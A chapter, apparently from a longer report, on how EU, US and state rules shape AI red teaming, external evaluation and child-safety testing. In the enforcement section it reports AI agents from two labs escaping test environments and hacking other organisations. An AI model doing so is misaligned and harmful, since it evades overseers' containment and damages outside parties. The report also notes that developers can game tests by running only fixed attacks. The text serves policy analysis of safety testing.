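The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) fills in much of the detail (GPAI is general-purpose AI). Signing is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models, and thinks it may influence practice elsewhere.

| Part of the code | What a developer that signs has to do |
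|---|---|
| Measure 3.2 | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour |
| Appendix 3.2 | Bring out the model's abilities as fully as likely misusers could |
| Measure 3.5 | Give independent evaluators free access after release |
| Measure 4.2 | Go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable |
| Measure 5.1 | Use safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and retraining |
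| Commitment 7 | Send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the release |

Measure 3.2 lists red teaming as an example method, alongside others such as benchmarks and simulations. Appendix 3.2 matters more to a red team because it covers the attacker's strength. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a developer might change the computing time, tools, prompts or training to match what real misusers could manage. If the likely attacker is a criminal group with programmers, a test by one person using a chat window for an afternoon wouldn't be enough.

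Measure 3.5 goes further than most of the voluntary guides. The outside evaluators get the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not train on their tests without permission or delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, except in rare cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. OpenAI's 2025 contracts, by comparison, required its written approval before assessors could publish anything.

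But the six-week limit protects evaluators who test a model after its release, too late to prevent it. A developer does not have to grant this access if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than another one. The code also requires an "adequate" number of evaluators but gives no figure.

When outsiders test an AI system before release, the developer can still control how their findings are judged and reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which outsiders chose their own methods, but the developer's staff rated the severity of the harm and wrote the reports.

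### The first enforcement cases

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model or have the model recalled (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

The first targets seem to be OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The first requests went to providers of the most advanced models and concern security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question in the requests is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

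*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

Whether the EU AI Act applies to the incidents is uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers what happens during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion covers an agent that escaped during a test. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure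 to assess risk during internal research. The code partly supports their view because it requires safeguards throughout a model's life, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law it is based on.

If the companies are right, the Act requires developers to attack their models but barely regulates how safely they do so before release. That would be a serious gap, because the most dangerous tests involve unreleased models with their safeguards switched off. If the Commission is right, developers also have a legal duty to contain the tests, and will have to document their closed networks and stop controls as carefully as their results.

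### Guidance and disclosure in the United States

Federal guidance on red teaming is voluntary for companies. President Biden's 2023 order directed NIST to write red teaming guidelines. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* of 2024, which includes red teaming among many suggested measures, stayed in place after the order was revoked.

Some states have passed laws that mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers (November 2026). Readers can see whether a published framework promises any red teaming, and complain if the promise is vague.

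Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. An auditor who compares a developer's conduct with its framework could catch a developer that promised red teaming and skipped it, but would find it harder to fault one that promised very little.

### When the test may be a crime

The law can also deter people from testing, because an outsider who attacks a company's model without permission risks a lawsuit or prosecution. Under Measure 3.5, developers that sign the European code promise not to retaliate against the independent evaluators they admit, as long as the evaluators follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses. The evaluators also must not endanger the public, use their findings as a threat, or deliberately disrupt the service or misuse confidential user data. The promise binds only the developer,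 so it doesn't protect evaluators from prosecution.

In most areas, a red teamer shows that a safeguard has failed by producing the forbidden output. In tests for child sexual abuse material, that output may itself be illegal to create or possess, whatever the tester's reasons. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, advises testers in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) to substitute lawful content and scenarios, chosen with the help of lawyers and child safety specialists.

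A service that bans all nudity, for instance, could test its image filter with lawful pictures of adults. If the filter misses them, it needs repair, but catching them doesn't guarantee that it would catch illegal images, which may differ in ways it handles badly. A good result from a substitute is weaker evidence than a bad one, and the report should name the substitute beside the result.

Record-keeping is also difficult, because a tester who saves every log and screenshot, as the Japanese institute advises, could be committing an offence. Testers may also find illegal material by accident, and companies then have to report it to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, or to another authority. The Tech Coalition has written a standard template for these reports. It makes clear that the material came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so the police don't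 waste time looking for one.

The Coalition asks lawmakers to allow clearly defined testing. They could, for example, license a few organisations to test directly under supervision. Until then, a company should agree with its lawyers, before testing starts, on what testers may attempt, how to handle illegal output, and who reports it. A general rule such as "test every kind of harm" would put a conscientious tester at legal risk.

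### A higher minimum or a better show

The record so far supports having some requirements. Feffer and colleagues found that developers tested very unevenly when they could decide for themselves how to do it. This year, what the two companies chose to give the AI Office wasn't enough, and the office could insist on more only because it had legal powers.

The case against a legal duty to test is that people tend to do what an inspector will check. If a safeguard blocks a fixed attack but not an adaptive one, as MELON did, its developer could run only the fixed attack and file a properly documented adversarial test with a perfect score. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* regards red teaming as a small part of the tools people need, and warns that they already promote it as a cure for most of AI's problems. A legal duty could encourage that belief by making a filed report look like proof of safety.

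Comparing companies by their number of failures can discourage testing. The Tech Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is very different from 500 in 10 million. The failure rate is 50 per cent in the first case and 0.005 per cent in the second. If a regulator or newspaper compares only the totals, both companies look equally bad, and the easiest way for either to improve is to test less. The Coalition's arithmetic is right, though its members would benefit from gentler treatment of their failures.

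Whether a requirement produces better tests depends largely on how much effort it takes to meet. Meeting a requirement to "conduct red teaming" takes almost none. It is much harder to fake a test by outsiders who have the version with the fewest safeguards and can publish after six weeks. A duty to report the attacker's budget and the number of attempts would also help, because readers could then see when a test was weak. The European code includes the outside testing, at least after release, and Part 8 could still include the reporting duty.

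Neither would help the hotel much. European law covers only the supplier's model. Part 7, according to its scope, offers only guidance, so it contains little that a vendor could fail to comply with. If a brochure describes a test as "in line with ISO/IEC 42119-7", the hotel should ask to see the test report.
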